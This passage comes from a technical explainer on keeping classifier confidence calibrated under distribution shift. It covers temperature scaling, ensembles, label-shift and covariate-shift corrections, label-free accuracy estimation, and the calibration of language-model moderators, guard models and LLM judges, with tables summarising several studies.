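4. Search for the T with the lowest log loss.
5. Divide the logits of all later inputs by this T.

With two classes, a logit difference of 4 means 98% confidence. At a temperature of 2, the difference halves to 2 and the confidence falls to 88%. A temperature below 1 makes the classifier more confident. At 0.5, the difference doubles to 8 and the confidence rises to 99.97%.

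For two classes, the best temperature satisfies a simple condition. Let Δ_i be the original logit difference for comment i, and let correct_i be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then:

Σ_i Δ_i · (confidence_i − correct_i) = 0

If every prediction had a logit difference of 4 and 88% of them were right, the fitted temperature would be 2. If the differences vary, larger ones count for more, so the fit mostly corrects the predictions that were initially most confident. A single temperature also can't repair a classifier that is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

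### Fitting on one population and testing on three

To test whether the repair still works under shift, the developers fit T on the calibration split from their own site and keep it fixed. They measure the signed gap, ECE and a proper scoring rule on all three test sets, before and after scaling. With two classes, scaling can't change the accuracy or the order of the confidences, so any change in the Brier score comes from calibration.

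The table shows what would happen in the running example if all comments within a population had the same confidence, an unrealistic assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple. Each figure is mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so negative values mean underconfidence.

| Temperature | Own site | Another site | Mentions the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | +1 | +7 | +14 |
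| 1.06 (fitted on own site) | 0 | +6 | +13 |
| 1.40 (fitted on the other site) | −6 | 0 | +7 |
| 1.93 (fitted on the group) | −13 | −7 | 0 |

The classifier was almost calibrated on its own site, so the temperature fitted there is close to 1 and barely improves calibration elsewhere. A temperature that calibrates it at the other site makes it underconfident on its own site. Su and colleagues found the same conflict between familiar and unseen subtypes.

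Scaling can also worsen calibration. If the classifier had been slightly underconfident on data from its own site, the fitted temperature would have been below 1 and would have increased the overconfidence on the other two test sets.

### Ensembles and temperature scaling under 80 corruptions

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of this kind in 2019. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them under 16 types of corruption, each at five intensities. They also predicted whether users would click on online advertisements, using a dataset of 37 million ads, and created shift by replacing categorical values with random ones.

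The study compared a plain network with the same network after temperature scaling and with several methods that average many predictions. Its ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks, each trained separately from a different random starting point. Dropout averages predictions from one network with different random parts switched off each time. The table shows ECE in points across the shifted versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

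| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile | Ad clicks: median | Ad clicks: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

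On images, temperature scaling lowered ECE even under corruption, but ECE still rose steeply as the corruption got stronger. On the ad data, scaling increased ECE. A fitted temperature below 1 would explain this, though the paper doesn't report the temperatures.

Ensembles did best on the more strongly corrupted images. An ensemble can lower its confidence on only some inputs, whereas temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every input. Suppose three networks estimate the probability that a comment is toxic. For a familiar insult, they give 97%, 96% and 95%, which average 96%. For a comment with unfamiliar slang, they give 95%, 90% and 40%, which average 75%.

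Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium and strong shift, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't seem to come from its size itself. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble, but running them took five times as much computation as running one. On the ad data, the ensemble had a better Brier score than the plain network but a slightly higher ECE.

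The study also tested a Bayesian method that learns a probability distribution for each network weight. It was the most robust method on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on larger problems. Versions that need less computation because they treat only the last layer this way did worse than the plain network on corrupted images.

All the shifts with valid labels in this study were synthetic. For text, the researchers trained a classifier on ten newsgroups and tested it on posts from ten others. The shifted posts belonged to none of the classifier's classes, so the researchers could only check whether confidence fell. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain on them.

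### Adding unrelated images to the calibration split

Roschewitz and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on natural shifts. For each of eight image tasks, they trained six networks from scratch and fine-tuned four or five pretrained ones. They trained each network in five ways, for a total of 420 models, and applied ten recalibration methods.

The most effective change for single networks was to mix unrelated images into the calibration split. The researchers used photographs of textures, even when the task was to classify mammograms. For temperature scaling, the procedure is:

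1. Take unlabelled images that have nothing to do with the task, about a tenth as many as the calibration split contains.
2. Label each with equal probabilities for all classes, such as 50% and 50%.
3. Fit the temperature on the combined data.

A classifier that is confident about a texture has a high log loss on it, so the fitted temperature rises. Suppose the developers in the simplified toxicity example add 10% unrelated text, and the classifier is as confident about it as about ordinary comments. The temperature then rises from 1.06 to 1.29. Overconfidence falls from 6 to 2 points on the other site and from 13 to 9 points for the religious group, but the classifier becomes underconfident by 4 points on its own site.

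Roschewitz and colleagues observed the same kind of trade-off. The added images improved calibration on shifted data on every task for networks trained from scratch, but on several tasks they made in-domain calibration worse, sometimes substantially. The texture photographs didn't have to resemble the task's images, which makes sense if they work mainly by raising the temperature. If so, they would probably worsen calibration under a shift that leaves a classifier underconfident.

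Energy-based scaling, which computes a separate temperature for each input, had earlier given the best results on corrupted images, but it used unrelated images and the other methods didn't. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave all the methods the same images, they found no significant differences between them under shift. Another method, which adjusts the temperature according to an input's distance from the training data, helped on some tasks, hurt on others and often made little difference.

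The best share of unrelated images varied by task. The researchers chose 10% after comparing several shares on these same datasets, so the benefit may be slightly smaller on a new task.

### Pretraining, training methods and the order of steps in an ensemble

Pretrained networks were better calibrated regardless of the recalibration method. To check that model size didn't explain this, Roschewitz and colleagues compared the same vision transformer with and without pretraining, and the pretrained version was better calibrated. Adding unrelated images to the calibration split further improved the pretrained networks' calibration.

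Developers can also discourage overconfidence during training. Label smoothing replaces a target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one, and entropy regularisation penalises very confident predictions. For networks trained from scratch, using both gave the lowest ECE under shift before recalibration on seven of the eight tasks, and neither was as reliable alone. After recalibration, the choice of training method made no consistent difference, so a team that plans to recalibrate doesn't need either technique.

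For ensembles, it is often better to leave out the unrelated images. Roschewitz and colleagues found that, with ensembles of three networks, adding them often made calibration worse on shifted data, and even more so on in-domain data. Averaging the networks' predictions already lowers confidence, so a higher temperature probably lowers it too far.

Scaling each network before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted data than averaging first and scaling afterwards, but on five tasks it gave higher ECE on in-domain data. An average of three calibrated networks tends to be underconfident on in-domain inputs. Scaling the average corrects this, but it also undoes some of the drop in confidence that helps under shift.

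The best overall results came from fine-tuning pretrained networks, scaling each one on in-domain data, and averaging them. The study covers only images, so a team with a text classifier would have to test this combination on its own shifted data.

### Satellite images under cloud

Temperature scaling had almost no effect in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of satellite images by Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026). They tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Most were pretrained, some on satellite or aerial images and others on everyday photographs. The researchers kept the encoders fixed and trained a linear classifier on top of each, for four datasets. They fitted the temperature on 400 clean images and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities.

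At the third level of cloud, average accuracy across the encoders fell from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling slightly raised the average ECE, from 40.0 to 40.3 points for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and from 24.1 to 25.1 points for those pretrained on everyday photographs. On clean images, both groups had an average ECE below 4 points before scaling, so the fitted temperatures were probably close to 1, as in the toxicity example.

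Ensembles helped only partly. For one encoder, Prithvi, an ensemble lowered ECE by 2.6 points at the third level of cloud but raised it by 2.7 points at the fifth. Each ensemble consisted of five linear classifiers that shared one encoder, so its members probably disagreed less than the separately trained networks in the 2019 study. A classifier based on a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud, but on clean images its ECE was 10.8 points, compared with 3.6 for the linear classifier.

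Choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean images would not have avoided the problem, because the encoders' ranking by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under the third level of cloud (rank correlation 0.07). Declining to classify the least confident 10% of images also stopped improving accuracy as the corruption grew stronger.

The encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had a higher average ECE than the other group under all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. This is consistent with the benefit of pretraining that Roschewitz and colleagues found, because it compares two kinds of pretraining. The two groups also differ in architecture and size, so Lehmann and colleagues don't attribute the gap to the pretraining data alone. The shifts were synthetic, and the results might differ if the encoders were fine-tuned.

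### Correcting for label shift

A developer who knows what kind of shift has occurred can do better than apply one temperature everywhere. For label shift, the correction uses only the class frequencies. Let π be the old share of toxic comments and π′ the new one. A calibrated probability p then becomes:

p′ = p · (π′/π) / [p · (π′/π) + (1 − p) · (1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

This multiplies the odds by a constant. For the troll campaign in the first section, which raised the share of toxic comments from 10% to 30%, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.30, 0.50 becomes 0.79, and 0.90 becomes 0.97. Unlike temperature scaling, the correction can change the predicted class, because comments with old scores between about 0.21 and 0.50 are now more likely toxic than not. With more than two classes, the developers multiply each probability by the ratio of the new class frequency to the old one, then rescale the results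 to sum to 1.

The developers can estimate the new frequency without labels. Suppose the classifier flags 65% of toxic comments and 5% of harmless ones on the original data, which makes it 92% accurate when 10% of comments are toxic (invented figures). Under label shift these two rates stay the same. If the classifier now flags 23% of all comments, then:

65% · π′ + 5% · (1 − π′) = 23%

π′ = (23 − 5) / (65 − 5) = 30%

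An error of 1 point in the share of flagged comments becomes an error of 1.7 points in the estimate of π′. The estimate is also biased if the assumption is wrong. Suppose the trolls use new insults, and the classifier catches only half of the toxic comments. It then flags 18.5% of all comments, and the formula gives 22.5% instead of the true 30%.

### Weighting examples under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the developers can reuse their old labels, giving more weight to the kinds of comment that are more common on the new site. The weight of a comment x is the density ratio:

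w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 comments from the original site are about sport, and the classifier is right on 800 of these and on 8,400 of the other 9,000. On a new site, half of all comments are about sport (all invented figures except the total and the overall 92%). Each sport comment gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each other comment a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The weighted accuracy is:

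(800 × 5 + 8,400 × 0.56) / 10,000 ≈ 86.7%

The developers can use the same weights to estimate calibration error or to fit a temperature for the new site.

Two sites usually differ in more than topic. A more general way to get the weights is to train a second classifier to tell the old site's comments from the new site's, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a comment a probability g of coming from the new site, and g is calibrated, the weight is g/(1 − g). A comment with g = 80% gets a weight of 4.

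The weights fail when the two populations barely overlap. Suppose half of the new site's comments are in a dialect that appears in only 10 of the 10,000 old comments. Each of those ten gets a weight of 500, and together they determine half of the estimate. One more mistake among them would lower the estimated accuracy by 5 points. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

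Here the effective sample size is about 40, so the 10,000 labelled comments give roughly as much information about the new site as 40 comments from that site would. If the dialect never appeared on the old site, no old comment could represent it. The weighted estimate would then describe only the other half of the new site's comments, and the omission would not be visible in the result.

Images often have this problem. The Camelyon17 hospitals stain their slides differently, so a network could probably distinguish nearly every slide from a new hospital from the old ones. Almost all the old slides would get weights near zero, and the estimate would depend on the few that looked most like the new ones.

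### Estimating accuracy without labels

If the developers don't know what kind of shift has occurred, they may still want to estimate accuracy before paying for labels. Mean confidence is a poor estimate, since it barely falls at the other site in the running example.

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, doesn't require calibrated confidences. The classifier is 92% accurate on the developers' own site, so they find the confidence threshold that 92% of the comments there exceed. The share of comments on the new site that exceed the same threshold is their estimate of accuracy there. If the threshold is 70% confidence and 88% of the new comments exceed it (invented figures), the estimate is 88%. The estimate is correct if there are as many wrong predictions above the threshold as correct ones below it. The method assumes that this balance, which holds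 on the developers' own site, also holds on the new one.

A third approach estimates accuracy from how often two models agree. The developers train two versions of the classifier with different random seeds and count how often they predict the same class on unlabelled comments. Suppose that, of the comments that 80% of all possible versions would call toxic, 80% really are toxic, and likewise for every other percentage. The correct label then behaves like the prediction of another randomly chosen version, so two versions agree with each other as often as either agrees with the label, and their agreement rate equals their accuracy. The estimate is too high when the versions make the same mistakes, for example because both have learned to treat the religious group's name as a sign of toxicity.

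Yu and colleagues tested these ideas by comparing ten label-free methods in ODP-Bench. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between each method's scores and the true accuracies of many models. A correlation of 1 means the method put the models in the right order, but its estimates could still all be 20 points too high. The table shows results for average thresholded confidence, the change in mean confidence between familiar and new data, and agreement.

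| Dataset and shift | Thresholded confidence | Change in mean confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet, repeated collection | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| FMoW, later years | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CivilComments | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.82 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
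| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| CheXpert, worst group | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 |

Thresholded confidence and agreement did well on several natural shifts, including the one closest to the toxicity example. But on Camelyon17, models whose predictions agreed more often tended to be less accurate at the new hospital. A developer can't tell from unlabelled data which of these cases a new site will resemble.

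Agreement seems to rank models well even when they are poorly calibrated. Its correlation was higher on RxRx1, the cell images from new laboratory batches, than on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, even though calibration was much worse on RxRx1.

### Failure on groups with misleading features

The last three datasets in the table test only the group on which classifiers usually do worst. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the worst group is blond men. Most blond people in the training data are women, so classifiers learn to rely on signs of a person's sex and confidently label blond men as not blond. No method in the comparison had a correlation above 0.7 on this group. On Waterbirds and CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, only one of the ten methods did.

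Yu and colleagues tested whether small groups are always this difficult by applying five of the methods to each category of PACS separately, such as only the dogs or only the houses. These categories are also subpopulations with a single correct label, but they weren't chosen for a misleading feature. The average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, which suggests that the misleading features cause the failure.

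The evidence is limited because PACS differs from the other three datasets in many ways and the CelebA test set contains only 180 images, so even the true accuracies there are uncertain by several points. Two of the ten methods also assume that class frequencies stay about the same, which is false for a group with only one class. But the feature that makes the predictions on blond men wrong also makes confidence high, so there is a clear reason for confidence-based methods to fail. The comments about the religious group could be a similar case, with 92% confidence and 78% accuracy.

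### Why every estimate needs an assumption

No method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data alone. In an invented example, two sites have the same 4,000 comments but different rules for what counts as toxic. The classifier is right on 3,360 comments (84%) at the first site, including 600 that contain swearing aimed at nobody in particular, which it labels harmless. Under the second site's rules, all 600 are toxic, so the classifier is right on only 2,760 (69%). Any method that uses only the comments and the classifier's outputs must give the same estimate for both sites, so the estimate is off by at least 7.5 percentage points for one of them.

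The same argument applies to recalibration, because the correct probabilities also differ between the two sites. Density-ratio weighting avoids the problem by assuming that both sites have the same rules, and the label-shift correction avoids it by assuming that toxic comments look the same on both sites. The developers can check some consequences of these assumptions without labels. For example, if the new site's comments contain words that never appeared on the old one, something other than the class frequencies has changed. But the developers can't detect a change in the rules without labels.

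The developers could estimate the classifier's accuracy on the other site to within about 4 percentage points either way by labelling only 300 randomly chosen comments from it, which is enough to notice a fall from 92% to 84%. They could also fit a temperature for that site on the same comments, but they would need other labelled comments from the site to test it.

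## Language-model classifiers and judges

A site could also moderate comments by asking a large language model whether each one is toxic, instead of training its own classifier. The model has no training set for this task, so "in-domain" means the labelled comments that developers use to choose the prompt and adjust the probabilities. Developers also use language models as judges to score other models' answers. In both roles the model produces text, so developers have to decide how to get a probability from it.

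### Three sources of probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before picking each one it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The first method uses the probabilities that these logits give. The prompt offers two options, (A) toxic and (B) not toxic, and the developers read the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. If these are, say, 60% and 20%, with the rest spread over other tokens, the developers divide 60% by the sum of the two, 80%, to get a 75% probability of toxicity. This score is continuous, like that of an ordinary classifier, but some companies don't provide token probabilities for their models.

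The second method is to ask the model how sure it is, for example on a scale from 1 to 10. This works with any model but gives only a few distinct values. If a model answers 8, 9 or 10 to almost everything, its ECE depends on three large groups of predictions, and developers can't set a threshold of 95%. They also need a rule for replies that contain no number.

In the third method, developers ask the same question several times with random sampling and use the share of replies that agree with the most common one as the confidence. With two classes and five replies, confidence can only be 60%, 80% or 100%. Suppose a model calls each comment in a large set toxic 90% of the time, and 90% of the comments are toxic. All five replies agree on 59% of the comments, which then get a confidence of 100%. The resulting ECE is about 11 points, even though the underlying probability is perfectly calibrated.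 More replies reduce this error but cost more.

An ECE therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and method. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared the methods on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. The table shows results for six open models, all released in 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE, label probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
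|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7 | 16.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8 | 18.9 |

For every model, stated confidence had the lower ECE, but label probabilities ranked errors better, as measured by AURC. Agreement over five replies ranked errors less well. A team that wants to send doubtful comments to a human should therefore prefer label probabilities where they are available, and recalibrate them afterwards. Scaling with a single temperature per model, between 2.7 and 9.0, cut their ECE to between a third and a sixth of its original value. At a temperature of 9, a confidence of 99.97% becomes 71%. Hu fitted the temperatures on half of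 the pooled items and tested them on the other half, so this result doesn't show whether they would work on a new source.

Hu also reports ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 3 points on harmful items and 73 on harmless ones. These figures mostly reflect the error rate in each group, as ECE does whenever items are split by label.

The wording of the options can matter as much as the choice of model. When Hu replaced the option letters with "flag" and "do not flag", the main type of error reversed in 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Developers should keep the order of the options the same in every test set they compare, or ask in both orders and average the probabilities.

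Guard models, which developers train specifically for moderation, had an average ECE of about 13 points in Hu's tests, compared with 20.5 for the general-purpose models. But one of the four guards missed half of the harmful items. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), another preprint, found that two of the most accurate guard models it tested were less well calibrated than LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average ECE at 8.75 points. The preprint also measured the share of all examples that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence, which is useful alongside ECE when software acts on confident predictions without a human check.

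### A fine-tuned model on new question sets

Many developers fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on labelled examples of their task. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and tested it on three other question sets. The last column gives the ECE of the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on questions from the test set's own source.

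| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE after training on ARC-Easy | ECE after training on the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (in-domain) | 92.8% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 18.3 | 17.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 25.4 | not reported |

Distribution shift probably explains little of the rise in ECE from 6.5 to 18.3 points on ARC-Challenge, because a model fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge itself was almost as badly calibrated (last column). If the shifted model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was the sum of its accuracy and ECE, which is between 97% and 99% on all four sets. With confidence that high on every set, its calibration error was close to its error rate, and harder questions raised both.

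Xie and colleagues found that calibration was best early in fine-tuning, then worsened while accuracy improved only slightly. Their method saves an early copy of the model and penalises the final model for moving away from the copy's predictions and from class probabilities based on its internal features. It lowered ECE to 9.3 points on ARC-Challenge, 2.5 on SciQ and 12.5 on CommonsenseQA, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge was about 2 points lower. These results come from one preprint, whose main comparison leaves out temperature scaling. A temperature fitted on ARC-Easy might give much of the same improvement with less effort.

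### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Developers often build text classifiers from several public datasets and split the combined data at random. In the workshop paper *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how this affects classifiers that separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The classifier was a logistic regression on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while reading a prompt. Such a classifier is a fourth source of probabilities, available only to developers who can run the model themselves.

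Fomin compared five-fold cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both training and testing, with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which treats each dataset as a domain in the way DomainBed treats each kind of image as a domain.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
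| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

All four models had nearly perfect and equally good results in cross-validation, so cross-validation could not have shown that the Qwen models would do worse on new datasets. The models differed even more on individual datasets. In one held-out dataset, the classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B recognised 98.9% of the prompts, while the one based on Qwen-3.5-2B recognised none.

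Part of the drop in AUC may come from how Fomin combined the results. A different classifier scores each held-out dataset, and the pooled AUC compares scores across these classifiers. If one classifier gives higher scores to everything, the pooled AUC falls even if that classifier separates its own prompts well. Accuracy on single datasets doesn't have this problem. On six datasets with official test splits, accuracy was 1 to 25 points lower when the whole dataset was held out, although the two figures for each dataset come from different samples of its prompts.

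A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time using features extracted from the activations, and 89.1% using the raw activations. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to know the label. A toxicity classifier could learn a similar shortcut if its toxic comments came from one forum and its harmless ones from another.

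It's less clear how much of the drop these shortcuts explain. Of the 50 features with the most weight in one classifier, 14 lost at least half their weight, or changed sign, when Fomin left out a particular dataset. Removing all 14 changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. On five datasets that contain both classes, the gap was still 12.5 points of accuracy. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, improved accuracy on held-out datasets by at most 0.7 points.

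Fomin measured accuracy and ranking, not calibration. But the best threshold varied widely between held-out datasets, which suggests that the probability corresponding to a given score also varied.

### Estimating whether a decision is correct

Some commercial guard models return only a decision, with no confidence score. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (*CorrectGuard*, preprint, October 2026) trained separate models to estimate the probability that such a decision is right. These correctness estimators receive the input and the guard's decision, but no internal data from the guard. The researchers tested them on decisions by three guards, holding out each of 13 datasets in turn.

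None of the estimators was well calibrated on new datasets. The lowest ECE in the results table was 20.6 points, for an estimator based on the language model Phi-4 and a guard called GPT-OSS-Safeguard, although the paper's text gives that figure for a different guard. Treating every GPT-OSS-Safeguard decision as certainly correct would give an ECE of 30.7 points, equal to the guard's error rate. These figures are averages over the 13 datasets, with ECE computed using ten bins for each dataset.

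The same estimator did better at ranking decisions, with an AUROC of 78% for telling right decisions from wrong ones, averaged over the datasets that contained both. The guards were wrong on 33% to 44% of all decisions, but with the best estimator for each guard, the software could keep 24% to 36% of decisions with an error rate of at most 10%. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose which decisions to check, not to estimate a guard's overall accuracy.

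GPT-5.4, prompted with ten examples, was better than the trained estimators at finding errors. It correctly judged 84% of the weakest guard's decisions, whereas accepting them all would have been correct 58% of the time. This may be because GPT-5.4 was a better moderator, since a model that can classify the text itself only has to compare its own answer with the guard's. The version the researchers used gave no token probabilities, so they couldn't measure its calibration.

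### Recalibrating judges across domains

A team that uses a language model as a judge might adjust the judge's scores on one kind of task and then reuse the adjustment on another. Afrin and Shihab tested how well this works in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a September 2026 preprint. They took 40 items from each of eight domains, including mathematics, reading comprehension, summarisation and programming, and had a small language model answer every item. Each judge was then given the question, a reference answer and the small model's answer, and rated the answer's correctness from 0 to 1. The researchers treated this rating as the probability that the answer was correct.

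They split the items in each domain into sets of 24 and 16. For every ordered pair of domains, they fitted an adjustment on the 24 items of the source domain and tested it on the 24 items of the target domain. The other 16 target items served as a small labelled sample of the new domain. The eight domains form 56 ordered pairs, so eight judges with up to 7 billion parameters gave 448 transfers. Four somewhat larger judges added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, added 56. Repeating the first 448 with answers from a second small model brought the total to 1,176.

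Afrin and Shihab chose the Brier score and log loss as their main outcomes because ECE depends on the bins, is biased on small samples, and can make a constant, uninformative judge look good. With 24 test items in four bins, even a perfectly calibrated judge with scores near 92% would have an average ECE of about 9 points. The table shows the first 448 transfers. Its Brier scores are the unadjusted average plus the reported changes, and "made worse" means the target Brier score rose.

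| Adjustment | Brier score | Change in log loss | ECE | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – | 39.3 | – |
| Platt scaling, source domain | 0.362 | −2.56 | 37.1 | 34% |
| Temperature, source domain | 0.267 | −3.87 | 28.1 | 13% |
| Temperature, all seven other domains | 0.251 | −3.92 | 27.1 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, 16 target labels | 0.278 | −2.32 | 25.7 | 12% |
| Temperature, 16 target labels | 0.243 | −3.90 | 25.4 | 9% |

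The log loss fell so much because some judges gave scores of 0 or 1 to answers whose true label was the opposite. The researchers moved these scores a millionth away from 0 or 1, where each such mistake still has a log loss of 13.8.

A judge that gave every answer a 50% chance of being correct would have a Brier score of 0.25. The unadjusted judges did much worse than this, and the best adjustment did only slightly better. Temperature scaling probably helped mainly by pulling extreme scores towards 50%, which is fairly safe in any domain. Platt scaling also has an intercept, so it can learn how often answers are correct in the source domain and wrongly apply that frequency to a domain where it differs.

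The paper's abstract reports that temperature scaling fitted on the target domain made 9% of transfers worse, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on the source domain. Most of that difference comes from the scaling method, because temperature scaling fitted on the source domain made only 13% worse, and the uncertainty intervals for 9% and 13% overlap almost completely. The 16 target labels made more difference for Platt scaling, reducing the share from 34% to 12%.

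The better judges gained less from source data. The four larger ones had an unadjusted Brier score of 0.299, and source-fitted Platt scaling made 55% of their transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, source-fitted scaling worsened the average score from 0.232 to 0.284, while Platt scaling with the 16 target labels improved it to 0.180. The Claude result covers only one judge, but both results suggest that developers should test an adjustment against no adjustment.

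### Why a small accuracy gap is not enough

Before reusing an adjustment, a team might check whether the two domains have similar accuracy. In the audit, accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, so it describes the model that answered the questions and not the judge. Let π_s and π_t be this share in the source and target domains, and let μ_s and μ_t be the judge's mean adjusted scores. If the scores match the source on average, so that μ_s = π_s, then:

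target calibration error ≥ |π_t − π_s| − |μ_t − μ_s|

In a hypothetical example, 70% of answers are correct in the source domain and 50% in the target, while the mean score falls from 70% to 65%. The mean score in the target domain is then 15 points above the accuracy, so the calibration error there is at least 15 points. A large gap in accuracy between domains can therefore prove that an adjustment fails, provided the scores don't shift by a similar amount.

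Afrin and Shihab use a simple case to show that a gap of zero proves nothing. In it, a judge scores half of all answers at 25% and the other half at 75%.

| | Correct among answers scored 25% | Correct among answers scored 75% | Correct overall | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source domain | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| First target domain | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| Second target domain | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50 points |

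Accuracy and the distribution of scores are the same in all three domains, but in the second target domain, higher scores go with lower accuracy. Detecting this requires labels matched to individual scores.

In the experiments, the accuracy gap was also a weak predictor. Its correlation with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With answers from the second small model, the correlation was only 0.09. If the researchers had computed the gap from the same labels as the outcome, the first correlation would have been 0.44. The judge's unadjusted Brier score on the 16 target items was a better predictor for both sets of answers.

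Afrin and Shihab also turned the inequality into a statistical test that rejects an adjustment when its target error must exceed a chosen limit. With 16 target labels, the test rejected no adjustments. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it detected only 13% of the adjustments whose error exceeded a limit of 10 points. A team with few labels would do better to use them to fit a temperature. Weighting the source examples to resemble the target didn't help either, because the questions in different domains overlapped so little that a simple text classifier could almost always tell them apart.

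Improving the probabilities did not always improve decisions. The researchers set a rule that accepts an answer if its score is at least 50% and gives a penalty of 0.5 for declining to decide. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains raised the average penalty from 0.51 to 0.73 because it pushed many scores below 50%.

With 40 items per domain, results for single transfers are very noisy, so only the averages are informative. Ten random splits gave similar averages, with target-domain temperature scaling always best or tied for best. Up to 21% of one judge's replies contained no usable number. The researchers gave these a score of 50%, but leaving them out hardly changed the results. All the evidence is in English and comes from this one preprint.

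### Comments that mention identity groups

Moderation models can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on small groups, as in the running example. In the single-author preprint *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments, the source of CivilComments in WILDS. On 20,000 test comments, the model had an error rate of 5.35% and an ECE of 1.3 points. Its ECE was 1.0 points on comments that mention no identity and higher on all eight groups tested.

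Small groups have higher ECEs by chance, and Surana did not correct for this. The last column gives a rough estimate, from the earlier formula, of the ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would get by chance at 92% confidence with 5 to 15 equal-mass bins.

| Comments that mention | Number | ECE | Rough noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 83 | 14.4 | 5–9 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 129 | 9.6 | 4–7 |
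| Black people | 146 | 9.5 | 4–7 |
| White people | 276 | 8.7 | 3–5 |
| Muslims | 247 | 7.1 | 3–5 |
| Men | 506 | 4.3 | 2–4 |
| Christians | 474 | 4.2 | 2–4 |
| Women | 566 | 3.9 | 2–4 |

Chance could explain most of the ECE for the last three groups. The measured values for the first five groups are above the floor, but the true errors are probably smaller than the values in the table. The floor would be higher if the model were less confident about these comments.

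Surana calls all eight differences from the other comments significant because their bootstrap intervals exclude zero. But resampling adds noise that raises ECE, which seems to have shifted the intervals upward. For comments about Black people, the estimated difference was 8.5 points, near the lower end of its interval of 7.7 to 18.0.

The error rates don't have this bias. The model's error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher on comments about white people, and 16.7 points higher on comments about Black people, than on comments that mention no identity.

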